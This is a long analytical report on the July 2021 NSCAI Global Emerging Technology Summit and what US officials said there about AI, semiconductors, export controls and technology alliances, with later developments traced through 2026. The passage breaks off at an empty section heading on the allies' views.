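# The NSCAI Global Emerging Technology Summit of July 2021: what Blinken, Austin, Raimondo and Sullivan said about AI

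## The commission and its summit

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary advisory body that the US Congress created in 2018 to study what artificial intelligence meant for national security. On 13 July 2021, less than three months before it closed, the commission held a one-day conference in Washington called the Global Emerging Technology Summit. Four senior members of the six-month-old Biden administration spoke there: National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They described a policy for competing with China in which the government would build up and protect the American technology base, above all semiconductors. It would also write the rules for new technologies with allied democracies and bring AI into the armed forces under a set of ethical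 principles.

### A commission with an end date

Congress created the commission through its annual defence policy law, the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, which was enacted on 13 August 2018. According to CSIS's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an event notice from a Washington think tank, the commission was to consider how to advance AI, machine learning and "associated technologies" for the country's security and defence needs. That wording does not mention China, but Fromer and Xu Klein, in the South China Morning Post article *US and allies must set 'democratic' rules for artificial intelligence*, described the commission as primarily a response to the risks that lawmakers saw in China's technological advances. By 2021 the commissioners' writing supported that description. Doubleday (2021), in *NSCAI to convene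 'Global Emerging Technology Summit'*, noted that they built most of their final report around a contest with China for supremacy in AI.

The commission had 15 members, drawn from technology companies, the national security world, business and universities. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Two other members had roles at the summit: Safra Catz, the chief executive of the software company Oracle, and Gilman Louie, a venture investor. Ylli Bajraktari ran the staff as executive director. He had earlier been chief of staff to H. R. McMaster, one of President Trump's national security advisors, according to a Hoover Institution biography.

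The commission could only make recommendations to the president and Congress, but both had acted on some of them by the July summit. Tara Rigler, its former spokesperson, told The Batch for its article *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* that lawmakers put 19 of the recommendations into the 2021 defence authorisation act. Federal News Network reported that the Pentagon also followed the commission's advice when it placed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office for speeding up military adoption of AI, directly under the deputy secretary of defense. The commission's mandate ended on 1 October 2021.

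### The report the speakers were answering

NSCAI's commissioners approved *The Final Report* in March 2021. It has 16 chapters in two parts, the first on defending the United States and the second on winning a wider technology competition. It also includes detailed "blueprints" for carrying out its recommendations. Work counted more than 100 recommendations.

The report's central message was that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era," as Schmidt and Work wrote in its opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. They thought the government's worst shortage was of people who could buy, build and use AI, and that a few extra posts for Silicon Valley recruits would not fix it. They also warned that the United States no longer made the most advanced chips, and that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of them. Schmidt and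 Work asked for perhaps $35 billion to revive domestic chip manufacturing and $40 billion for federal AI research, and called the second sum a "modest down payment". They expected total federal spending to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They also wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, as a technology counterpart to the National Security Council. In his speech at the summit, Sullivan discussed the money and the talent shortage but did not mention such a council.

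The report's best-known goal was for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the Pentagon, this meant having the foundations for widespread use of AI in place by that year, not having AI in use in every unit. The commissioners said that even with these foundations, the armed forces would be at a disadvantage on the battlefield unless they changed how they planned to fight.

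Schmidt and Work wrote that the government could not manage alone and needed to enlist "its oldest allies and new partners", and a chapter of the report dealt with an international technology order favourable to free societies. C4ISRNET's *Global leaders seek new technology partnerships to counter threat posed by China* identified technology alliances as one of the commission's key recommendations. But the commissioners also wanted the White House to look for areas of international cooperation, and they wanted to involve competitors as well as allies in steps to reduce the dangers of autonomous weapons.

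Work's emphasis had shifted a little by July. In the March letter, he and Schmidt had written that the AI competition was "also" a contest of values, after several paragraphs on weapons, cyberattacks and economic strength. At the summit, Federal News Network quoted Work as saying that the report was "not primarily about national defense" and that the competition was one of values "at its core". This message was more inviting to foreign governments, few of which would have attended to hear about American military advantage.

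### The programme

When the commission announced the summit on 18 May, Schmidt said its purpose was to bring public and private leaders together to look for ways to advance "prosperity, security, and innovation through stronger international partnerships". At the summit, Catz said the commission's first conference had been about getting out of silos inside the United States, and this one was about getting out of them globally (NATO transcript, *Remarks by NATO Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană*, Geoană, 2021).

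Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, opened the day with a warning about China. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he told the audience not to underestimate the skills of the Chinese people, and said that "in many areas" Chinese competitors were now releasing products and technologies ahead of every Western rival. He accused Beijing of widening its influence by offering other authoritarian governments the means to monitor dissidents. He believed it hoped to control the next generation of digital infrastructure and build its own values into it, at the expense of transparency, accountability and fair dealing between countries.

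Warner rated China's technical standing higher than the commission had. Schmidt and Work had called China an AI "peer" in many areas and a leader in only some applications. Warner was talking about technology in general, where Chinese firms had strong positions in fields such as telecoms equipment, so the two judgements do not directly contradict each other. But anyone who took his remark as a summary of the commission's findings on AI would have got a bleaker impression than the report gave.

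The order of the later speeches has to be pieced together from separate sources. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, joined Louie at 10:15 am Washington time (10:15 pm in Singapore), according to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Participation* (2021). Sullivan spoke before Austin, since the White House text has him telling the audience that they will hear from the defense secretary later. Blinken spoke towards the end of the day. The only listing with a start time, Clip.Africa's *secretary blinken delivers remarks at the nscai global emerging technology summit*, gives 5 pm. It is a copy of a livestream notice on an obscure video site and would be weak evidence alone, but the time is consistent with the official 26-minute film of the speech, which went online at 6:31 that evening. Raimondo's place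 in the order is unknown.

Air & Space Forces Magazine listed leaders from India, Japan, Australia, South Korea, New Zealand, NATO and the European Union among the foreign speakers. All four members of the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) were represented. On the magazine's list, Europe was represented only by its common institutions, not by individual governments. Speakers also came from Singapore and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Catz moderated a panel with OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann, NATO Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană and the EU's ambassador in Washington, Stavros Lambrinidis.

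The magazine probably overstated the speakers' agreement when it reported that all of them regarded China as the "pacing threat". "Pacing challenge" is the Pentagon's term for the rival against which it measures its own progress, and Sullivan talked about China at length without using that term or anything close to it. C4ISRNET described a looser consensus that democracies had to work together to invest in technologies such as AI and 5G and shape the standards for them. Governments could agree to that without adopting the American military's view of China.

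### Who was in the room

The summit was held partly in person and partly online, though some descriptions call it a virtual event. The May announcement had left the format open because Washington was only then beginning to lift its COVID-19 restrictions. By July the organisers could fill at least part of a hall.

Austin attended in person. Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions his live audience, and an official Defense Department photograph, *Secretary Austin addresses NSCAI* (Sanders, 2021), shows him speaking at the summit in Washington. Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To 'Responsible AI'* (2021) reports that Austin only smiled when Work congratulated him on having "finally fixed JEDI", the $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract that the department had just cancelled after years of trouble.

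Blinken also appeared in person, judging by the commission's photograph of the speech in *Secretary of State Tony Blinken Sets Out Vision for Global Technology Diplomacy* (Peterson, 2021). The evidence for Raimondo is weaker. Fromer and Xu Klein write that she addressed the summit "in Washington", and an article shared in the U.S. Department of Commerce's newsletter describes her as speaking "at an event in Washington, DC". Reporters could have used either phrase for someone appearing by video, though she had little reason to do so when her office was in the same city. The same is largely true of Sullivan, who referred to "this audience" but gave no other indication of where he was.

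Most of the identifiable remote speakers were abroad. NATO (2021) described Geoană's appearance as online, and Balakrishnan used Zoom. When Catz introduced the panel, she looked for Geoană ("there you are"), named Cormann, and then described Lambrinidis as "with me", which suggests that Geoană and Cormann were on screens and Lambrinidis was on the stage. It is unclear whether any of the speakers from India, Japan, Australia, South Korea or New Zealand travelled to Washington.

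The summit took place on Tuesday 13 July 2021, the date on the official photograph, the NATO transcript and the Singaporean transcript. *Defense Secretary Austin calls for ethical AI development* (Adamczyk, 2021), a wire report, puts Austin's speech on Wednesday, which would be 14 July. A June date also turns up, but it is impossible because Sullivan mentioned an internet shutdown in Cuba "this past Sunday", which was 11 July.

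### The surviving record

The four officials' speeches are not equally well preserved. Sullivan's is the easiest to consult because the archived Biden White House site has the full text "as delivered", including apparently unscripted asides such as a joke about how awkward the acronym of a Senate research bill is to say.

Austin's and Blinken's departments also published texts. *US Executive Branch Update* (2021), a daily bulletin from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, includes an "As Delivered" transcript from the Defense Department and Blinken's remarks from the State Department in its recap of government announcements for 13 July. *Secretary Blinken delivers remarks* (2021), a video on the US military's media service, DVIDS, shows his speech. These official versions are useful because press paraphrases are not always reliable. Federal News Network, for instance, reported that Austin called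 the AI race a "pacing challenge", but in the sentence that Breaking Defense quoted word for word, the pacing challenge is China. Austin's department plans for a rivalry with that country rather than a race in one technology.

There is no transcript of Raimondo's speech. The law firm's bulletin has no entry from the Commerce Department, and the department's own newsletter relied on a journalist's account. Only a handful of quotations remain, chosen by reporters with an interest in China or in chips. They are good evidence that Raimondo talked about both subjects, but they don't reliably indicate how much weight she gave either one in the whole speech.

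### The successor

After the commission closed, Schmidt became chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private non-profit organisation, and Bajraktari, who had run the commission's staff, became the project's president. At an event with Schmidt and Work that George Washington University (2022) hosted in September 2022, a speaker called the project a "follow-on" to the commission and said that its new report reached the same conclusion, that the United States was in a technological competition with China and had to win it.

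The project also kept the summit's name, and held its first Global Emerging Technology Summit on 16 September 2022. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, began by recalling what he had told the commission a little over a year before. At another summit on 21 September 2023, Gallagher spoke by video as head of the House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In *Chairman Gallagher's Virtual Remarks*, he described that party as set on turning AI into a weapon against democracy. According to SCSP's *Global Emerging Technology Summit* page, the project kept the 2021 mix of live and recorded speakers.

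In 2021, though, the officials were replying to a commission that Congress had created and could question. From 2022 they were guests of a private organisation under the same chairman, and AI companies had prominent places on the programme. The agenda for one of the later summits, at the Ritz-Carlton in Washington, lists separate conversations with a vice president of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. By then the United States had placed export controls on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

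## Investment, chips and technology controls

Export controls took up only a few lines of Sullivan's July 2021 speech. He spent the first half on a short history of the digital age, then described policies meant to change its direction.

### Three waves

In the first wave, until about the end of the 1990s, people in the West assumed that new technology would naturally favour democracy. Radio had helped to bring down the Berlin Wall, and the internet seemed likely to do the same on a larger scale. The United States was also strong in hardware. According to the White House transcript, Sullivan said that it had more than 35% of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity in 1990, and that the two largest telecoms equipment makers at the end of the decade were America's Lucent and Canada's Nortel.

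Sullivan called the second wave an "authoritarian counterrevolution". China's leaders feared the internet might spread democracy, so they set out to make it work for autocracy. Their Golden Shield Project produced a censorship system and the Great Firewall, which cuts the Chinese internet off from the rest of the world. They also built Skynet, a video surveillance network. Sullivan said this and similar programmes combined hundreds of millions of cameras with software that recognises faces and gaits, though he conceded that none of it worked "seamlessly". Over the same period, the American share of chip-making capacity fell by two thirds, and the United States lost the ability to make the most advanced chips.

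Sullivan asked whether democracies could "engineer" the third wave, which had not happened yet, by building open, secure technology that strengthened their own institutions. Otherwise, he expected networked surveillance to spread around the world and rivals to use their hold on supply chains for coercion.

His chip figures are sound. Fortune (2021) put the American share at 37% in 1990 and 12% in 2021. But they don't fit his story of an authoritarian comeback very well, because the most advanced production had gone to Taiwan and South Korea, both democracies. Ahram Online's *America's Many Chip Vulnerabilities*, a syndicated commentary from 2025, gives a forecast that China will have only 2% of the world's capacity for chips below ten nanometres in 2032. The United States depended on factories within China's military reach for its advanced chips, and that would have been a problem even if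 the internet had stayed as free as people hoped in 1995.

Sullivan accused China of stealing intellectual property and paying "rule-shattering subsidies", but he also faulted the West for undervaluing its technological lead and not seeing how fragile it was. He said that both American parties had for decades had a "reflexive" allergy to industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries. This admission was useful to his administration, which was asking Congress for tens of billions of dollars to support one industry.

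He then named four lines of effort: investing in the country's advantages, promoting democratic values, protecting the technology, and organising "the rules of the road" with allies. Washington could do much of the investing and protecting by itself, through spending and law, but promoting values and organising rules depended largely on standards bodies and foreign partners.

### Research money, competition and talent

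The main investment measure was the US Innovation and Competition Act (USICA), which the Senate had passed on 8 June. *U.S. Commerce chief urges Congress to act on chip funding by August* (Shepardson, 2021) reports that the bill provided $52 billion for semiconductor production and research and authorised another $190 billion to help the country compete with Chinese technology. Congress would have to approve the authorised money in a separate vote. Sullivan presented the bill as a way to reverse a decades-long decline in federal research and development. He called its chip-funding part, the CHIPS Act, "crucial" for American leadership in semiconductors and for the security of supply.

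Sullivan also counted competition policy as part of national security. The week before, President Biden had signed an executive order that called for closer scrutiny of mergers and rules on how companies collect data. Sullivan said that American technology leadership had been built "on competition, not on concentration". On this view, the United States did not need to shelter a few giant companies to keep up with China.

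Sullivan said that China produced four times as many graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as the United States. China's population of 1.4 billion was also a little over four times as large, so the two countries produced STEM graduates at about the same rate per head. The total still matters in a technology race, and the United States could not close the gap with its own students, but it could recruit from abroad. Sullivan said that about 9 in 10 overseas students who took an AI doctorate in the United States then took a job there. He wanted to keep that rate and extend it to related fields, but he did not announce any change to visa rules.

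### Raimondo on chips

Raimondo argued for the chip money more bluntly. The fullest surviving report of her speech is Wired's article of 14 July 2021, *The US Needs to Get Back in the Business of Making Chips*, which the U.S. Department of Commerce excerpted in its newsletter. She told the summit that it was "a national security risk" if the country did not start producing more semiconductors. She said the overall market share showed only part of the problem, and found it "more alarming" that the United States made zero percent of leading-edge chips. This was the stronger argument, because a country with 12% of world capacity might get through a crisis by rationing its chips, but the United States would have no domestic supply of leading-edge chips to ration.

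She also told the summit, according to a news flash on the investing site Moomoo, that what kept her awake at night was the chance that Congress would reject the bill or take too long over it. The flash reads as if it had been translated back into English, so the gist is more reliable than the wording. It fits what she had told Reuters two weeks earlier, that she wanted Congress to finish before its August recess.

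Raimondo also spoke at a separate Fortune event in the week of the summit, and her remarks there are easy to confuse with her summit speech. Goodkind (2021), in *Biden administration sounds the alarm on the semiconductor crisis*, reported that she told Fortune's audience the country had "fallen very far behind" in semiconductors. Asked about China, she said, "we have to run faster in America". She also told the magazine that $52 billion was "not nearly enough" and that she hoped it would attract about $100 billion in private investment. She had used the same phrase about the $52 billion in June, in Axios' *Commerce secretary on U.S. chip crisis* (2021), where she accepted that foreign chipmakers could build some of the new factories if they came from allied countries. No surviving report of the summit speech records her calling the sum too small.

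Raimondo was right to worry about the delay. The House of Representatives passed a separate bill, the America COMPETES Act, and in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo* she urged the two chambers to settle their differences. In late July 2022 the Senate advanced a slimmer version, called CHIPS-plus, with more than $50 billion for chipmakers, as Marketplace's *Commerce Secretary Raimondo on why we need to produce chips* (2022) reported. Biden signed the result, the CHIPS and Science Act, that August, a year after her deadline. Barr (2023), in *CHIPS Act will strengthen US national security by boosting access to semiconductors*, put the whole package at $280 billion. About $52 billion of it was for chips, the same amount the Senate had originally approved.

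### Protecting the technology

Most of what Sullivan said about protection concerned cybersecurity. The day before the summit he had sworn in Chris Inglis as the first National Cyber Director, and he promised new measures against ransomware that same week. He then said the administration had set up a security review for foreign technology that handles Americans' data and added criteria for software applications, because rivals saw large data sets as a strategic asset.

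Sullivan said that export controls and investment screening both had to be ready for "intense technology competition". Export controls ban the sale of sensitive technology abroad or require a license for it, and investment screening lets the government block foreign purchases of American companies. Sullivan said the United States was working on both with partners through "quieter initiatives", but he did not name any products or companies.

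Sullivan said that officials were looking at American investment going to rivals, which could "circumvent the spirit of export controls". For example, an American fund that could not sell an advanced chip to a Chinese company could still finance and advise a Chinese company trying to design one. Until then, investment screening had dealt with money coming into the United States.

### A larger lead

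Sullivan again presented a four-part strategy at the successor project's first summit in September 2022. Talent, which had been a point under investment in 2021, replaced the promotion of democratic values as one of the four parts. He now discussed values mainly under alliances.

The larger change was in export controls. According to the White House text, Sullivan said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", which required it to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough, and that the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in basic technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

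The two aims lead to different rules. Under the sliding scale, Washington could let China buy better chips each year, as long as American chips improved too. To make the lead as large as possible, it has to hold China's chips where they are while its own improve, and no lead is ever large enough. Sullivan also said that the restrictions the United States and its allies had put on Russia earlier that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that such controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time as well as prevent sales.

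In October 2022, the Commerce Department introduced the first broad controls on advanced chips for China, which also covered the equipment for making them. The department has since expanded the controls, "albeit in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials continued to describe the aim more narrowly than Sullivan had. In *‘We look at this every day’* (Gomez, 2024), Raimondo said that the United States had "no interest" in separating the two economies and would keep selling China billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, but not the sophisticated ones that could help its military.

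The outbound investment rules took longer. Sullivan said in 2022 that the administration was still "making progress in formulating an approach". Biden signed an executive order on the subject in August 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025, three and a half years after the hint at the summit. The rules ban some American investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies and require investors to report others.

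### The controls under Trump

President Trump's second administration has both loosened and tightened the controls. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. Trump's officials announced in May that they would not enforce it. They had already halted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the American limits, and they allowed sales again three months after the halt, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

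In January 2026 the administration went further and began to consider licences for the H200, a much stronger chip, case by case. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. Approving these sales is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping the largest possible lead.

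In July Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary of commerce, told Congress that exports of the chips had been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and let in only limited numbers. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but in November Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said that it had stopped shipping them. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

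The same month, the Commerce Department closed a gap in the controls that had let Chinese companies rent time in foreign data centres on the best chips, which they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

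The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies headquartered in America are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

Congress may go further. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang about the smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China, and the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reported that two House committees wanted new legislation before the end of the year.

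### Do controls slow China or spur it?

The objection that pressure on China would help Chinese chipmakers was already circulating in the week of the summit. Goodkind wrote then that trade tension under Trump, who had cut Huawei off from American chips in 2020, had "spurred" China to speed up its own chip programmes. In the commentary that Ahram Online republished, Campanella and Haigh (2025) argued against the later controls, writing that coercion had proved ineffective and "may have even accelerated Chinese innovation". They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The Chinese market is now better evidence than DeepSeek's success. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that home-made chips had already cornered that market by August 2026, when the first H200s were reaching ByteDance and Tencent.

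China's ambitions are older than the controls, which at most changed the speed of an existing programme. By Sullivan's own account, Huawei was laying the groundwork for its global business in the mid-1990s, and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, started up in 2000.

The best evidence that the controls also slow China down is that Chinese companies rent American chips abroad and buy smuggled ones, which they would have little reason to do if domestic chips worked as well. Even an article in a Chinese state newspaper, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), cites Chinese analysts who thought that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing power, and that demand for cheap AI services could speed the move to domestic chips. The article also mentions a CNBC report that the restrictions, along with limits on copying the behaviour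 of American models, could widen the gap between the two countries' leading models through 2027.

Both effects are probably real. A shortage of the best chips holds back the training of the most advanced models now, but it also guarantees customers for Chinese chipmakers, which will be stronger later. The answer therefore depends a good deal on how much the next few years matter. Accepting a stronger Huawei in 2035 makes more sense for someone who expects AI to change the balance of power by 2030 than for someone who expects a long contest.

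Huang and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disagree along roughly these lines in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huang says licensed sales preserve American influence and restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. Amodei says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who want them.

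The H200 episode counts against Huang's argument. Washington offered the chips and Beijing turned most of them away, so China's market was protected even with sales allowed. Huang's supporters can reply that the earlier controls made Beijing more wary. That may be true, but it is an argument against the controls Washington imposed in 2022, and lifting controls now would not restore the trust.

### The subsidies

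Campanella and Haigh were much kinder to the other half of Sullivan's programme, domestic production. They thought it a mistake to play this down, as Trump was doing when he called the CHIPS Act a waste of money. A copy of their commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) cites a Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that planned investments would give the United States almost 30% of world capacity for chips below ten nanometres by 2032. Raimondo's figure for the leading edge in 2021 was zero, though the comparison is rough because "leading edge" is a narrower category. The forecast also comes from a lobby group whose members receive the subsidies, and it assumes that they build what they have planned.

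Federal chip funding has continued under Trump, but on different terms. In October 2026 the government announced final awards of up to $389 million to four companies for research on power semiconductors and related materials, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) described a shift from subsidising chip factories towards supporting a broader range of AI computing technology.

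The sharpest break with the original design was the Trump administration's deal with the American chipmaker Intel. Sullivan had said in 2022 that the aim was to "crowd in" private capital, not to replace it. The administration instead took a 10% stake in Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants that the company had already won. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing court documents, that the Commerce Department had told Intel the deal was not a negotiation. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

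## Shared rules and alliances

Blinken's speech dealt with the half of Sullivan's programme that Washington could not carry out alone. He said it was "not enough" to condemn techno-authoritarianism, or a state's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control people. Hansler's CNN report, *Blinken lays out pillars for cyber diplomacy*, quoted him as saying that democracies also had to "make the positive case for our own approach" and then deliver on it. Governments that want a cheap phone network or police camera system still need a supplier, even if they have been warned about Chinese surveillance.

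### The six pillars

Blinken divided the State Department's work on cyber and technology policy into six "pillars". He gave a concrete measure for some, but others were little more than aims.

Blinken's first aim was to reduce the security risks from cyberattacks and new technologies. He said the United States had brought countries together behind the view that international law applies in cyberspace in peacetime as well as in war. He also wanted governments to name points of contact, so that in a major incident "we actually know who to call". When Washington blamed Russia for cyber intrusions that April, NATO, the European Union and 22 countries supported the finding, according to ShareAmerica, a State Department website.

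Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, also came under this pillar. Blinken said the administration was raising it with Russia, and that countries harbouring cyber criminals had to act "or we will". Russia arrested members of one gang, REvil, in January 2022, but it invaded Ukraine the following month and the cooperation went no further. A later editorial from Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, quotes Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security advisor, as saying that Russia still let ransomware gangs operate "with impunity". Washington had more success with other governments. By November 2021 its officials were briefing representatives of 35 countries on a joint Counter-Ransomware Initiative (Horne, 2021, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Emily Horne on Continued International Counter Ransomware Efforts*).

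The second pillar was to stay ahead in the technology competition with China. Blinken's supply chain plans fit this pillar. Peterson reports that Blinken wanted to make more critical technologies, such as semiconductors, at home and to "friend-shore" and "near-shore" their supply, which means moving production to friendly or nearby countries.

The third was to defend an open, secure and interoperable internet. Blinken said that country after country was putting up firewalls and shutting down networks to silence dissent. He promised to "step up the fight", in the words of Vumetric's *US to Seek Global Rules on AI misuse, Blinken Says* (2021), but press accounts of the speech mention no specific measures.

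The fourth was to set technical standards and norms for new technologies. Blinken wanted companies to lead the work on standards, through a transparent process based on consensus. He expected this to lower trade barriers, help products work together and improve their quality.

The fifth was to make technology "work for democracy" by countering disinformation and the misuse of surveillance tools. The measure he offered was nonbinding guidance to help American companies check that their products would not be used for repression. He said "we've released" the guidance, but ShareAmerica dates it to 2020, when Trump was president.

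The sixth was cooperation, because the United States could not deliver the other five by itself. VOA's *Democracies Must Shape the Strategic Technology Landscape*, an editorial giving the official view, treats cooperation as the most important of the six.

### Norms for military technology

Blinken also wanted countries to agree on how their armed forces should use new technologies. He compared this with the rules they had "hammered out" for conventional and nuclear weapons, and said such an agreement would limit proliferation and help prevent escalation and accidents.

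The nuclear comparison is limited because inspectors can count missiles and warheads, while a military AI system is largely software, which its owner can copy or change quickly. Rules about how to use AI are therefore more practical than limits on how much of it a country has, and they resemble the laws of war more than arms control. Unlike most of Blinken's programme, they also need the agreement of rivals, because an understanding among democracies about avoiding accidental escalation does little good if the other side in a crisis has not accepted it.

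The main result was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing countries commit to using military AI in line with international law, having senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, and being able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 revision dropped this. Biden and Xi Jinping separately agreed on the need for such control in November 2024, so the norm closest to Blinken's nuclear analogy came from direct talks with China, the main US rival.

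### Rebuilding the State Department

Blinken admitted that his department was short of people who understood technology. He recalled chairing meetings in the Obama years where he needed scientists in the room just to tell him whether he needed scientists in the room. He had asked his two deputies, Wendy Sherman and Brian McKeon, to recommend how to build this expertise. He also promised the department's first data strategy within weeks, and hoped that data could help it predict civil conflicts and famines. USICA, the Senate's research and chip-funding bill, would have added a Technology Partnership Office under an ambassador-at-large.

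Of his promises, Blinken kept this one most clearly. The State Department announced a cyber bureau that autumn and opened it in April 2022 as the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, led by an ambassador-at-large. In May 2024 the department published an international strategy covering norms for cyberspace, sanctions on ransomware gangs and data policy, as Axios' *State Department unveils roadmap for cyber diplomacy* (2024) reported.

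Blinken had said he wanted to leave his successor "clear leadership, lines of authority, organizational homes". His successor, Marco Rubio, rearranged them in a 2025 reorganisation plan that put the bureau on the department's economic side and created a separate Bureau of Emerging Threats for the security side of cyber and AI.

### How a standard carries a political choice

Technical standards are agreed specifications that products must meet to work together. In C4ISRNET, Senator Warner gave a reason for a secretary of state to care about them: "embedded in technology standards often come a country or society's values".

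If an international standard for surveillance cameras required every record of a face to include a field for ethnicity, manufacturers that want to sell worldwide would build the field in. Cities that bought the cameras would then get a tool for sorting people by ethnic group, whether or not they asked for one. A standard that kept faces on the device and deleted them after a day would make this abuse much harder. Governments often copy international standards into their own regulations, so a committee of engineers can shape the law in countries that had no one on the committee. A company whose patents are needed to meet a standard can also collect fees from everyone who uses it.

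In the standards bodies, Blinken wanted companies to lead, while Sullivan had the slightly different aim of seeing democracies, rather than autocracies, "get traction and drive outcomes". If governments push hard enough to secure a democratic outcome, companies are no longer really leading, and the process starts to resemble the state-directed approach that American officials criticise in China.

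Raimondo put the aim most bluntly, telling the summit, "We can't let China write the rules around AI," according to Fromer and Xu Klein. (An Epoch Times report carried by the broadcaster NTD quotes her as saying "rules of the road".) She said AI development and regulation should be consistent with freedom and openness, intellectual property protection, human rights and privacy.

One item on that list, intellectual property, is as much a commercial interest as a democratic value. She had given a different list a few weeks earlier, on a panel with Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission, where she based the rules on "anti-discrimination, against bias, equity, and transparency", according to Nextgov's *U.S., EU Create Council to Consider and Coordinate Tech Standards*. The two lists are compatible, but they would produce different laws. A rule against bias might require a company to let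 outsiders test its model, and the company might refuse because the model is its intellectual property.

At a later meeting in South Korea, Blinken said that democracies had to be ahead in developing AI if they were to "lead the world in setting the norms" for its use, as quoted in VOA's *Promoting Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. His argument links the diplomacy to the spending on chip factories and research. But the EU's data protection law is a strong counterexample. Europe had no technology companies to match the American giants, yet a large market and an early law were enough for it to influence rules elsewhere. Lambrinidis, the EU's ambassador, told the summit that California and other states were moving the same way.

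### Many small arrangements

The administration already had several new partnerships. The largest was the US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC), announced in June. Its subjects included technical standards, supply chains, data, human rights, export controls and the screening of foreign investments. In March, the Quad countries had set up a working group on supply chains, 5G and standards, which would also look out for technologies that needed a policy response. The United States also had a new science and technology partnership with Britain, and agreements with Japan and South Korea on subjects from semiconductors to genomics and quantum technology. The agreement with Japan dated from a summit in April, according to JIIA (2022), a report from the Japan Institute of International Affairs.

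Sullivan conceded that these efforts did not fit into "a single neat forum". He said experience had shown that this "modular approach" was more flexible and got more results, and that many allies preferred it for those reasons. Blinken similarly wanted "strong networks — plural" of countries, companies and universities.

Catz told the summit that the commission had recommended something bigger, an Atlantic and Pacific partnership on strategic technology, and Warner called for a multilateral technology alliance. JIIA's *The US Strategy for Emerging Technologies and the Issue of "Consensus" Building* (2021), published five days before the summit, gives some support to Sullivan's side. Using 5G and AI as examples, it found that the issues varied with the technology, how widely society already used it, and the interests of private companies. Countries that agree about the risks of a Chinese phone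 network may not agree about facial recognition, and a single alliance would have to wait for its slowest member on every subject.

The weakness of the modular approach is that its small arrangements are easy to drop. None was a treaty, and each depended on the governments of the day wanting to keep meeting.

### What the allies said

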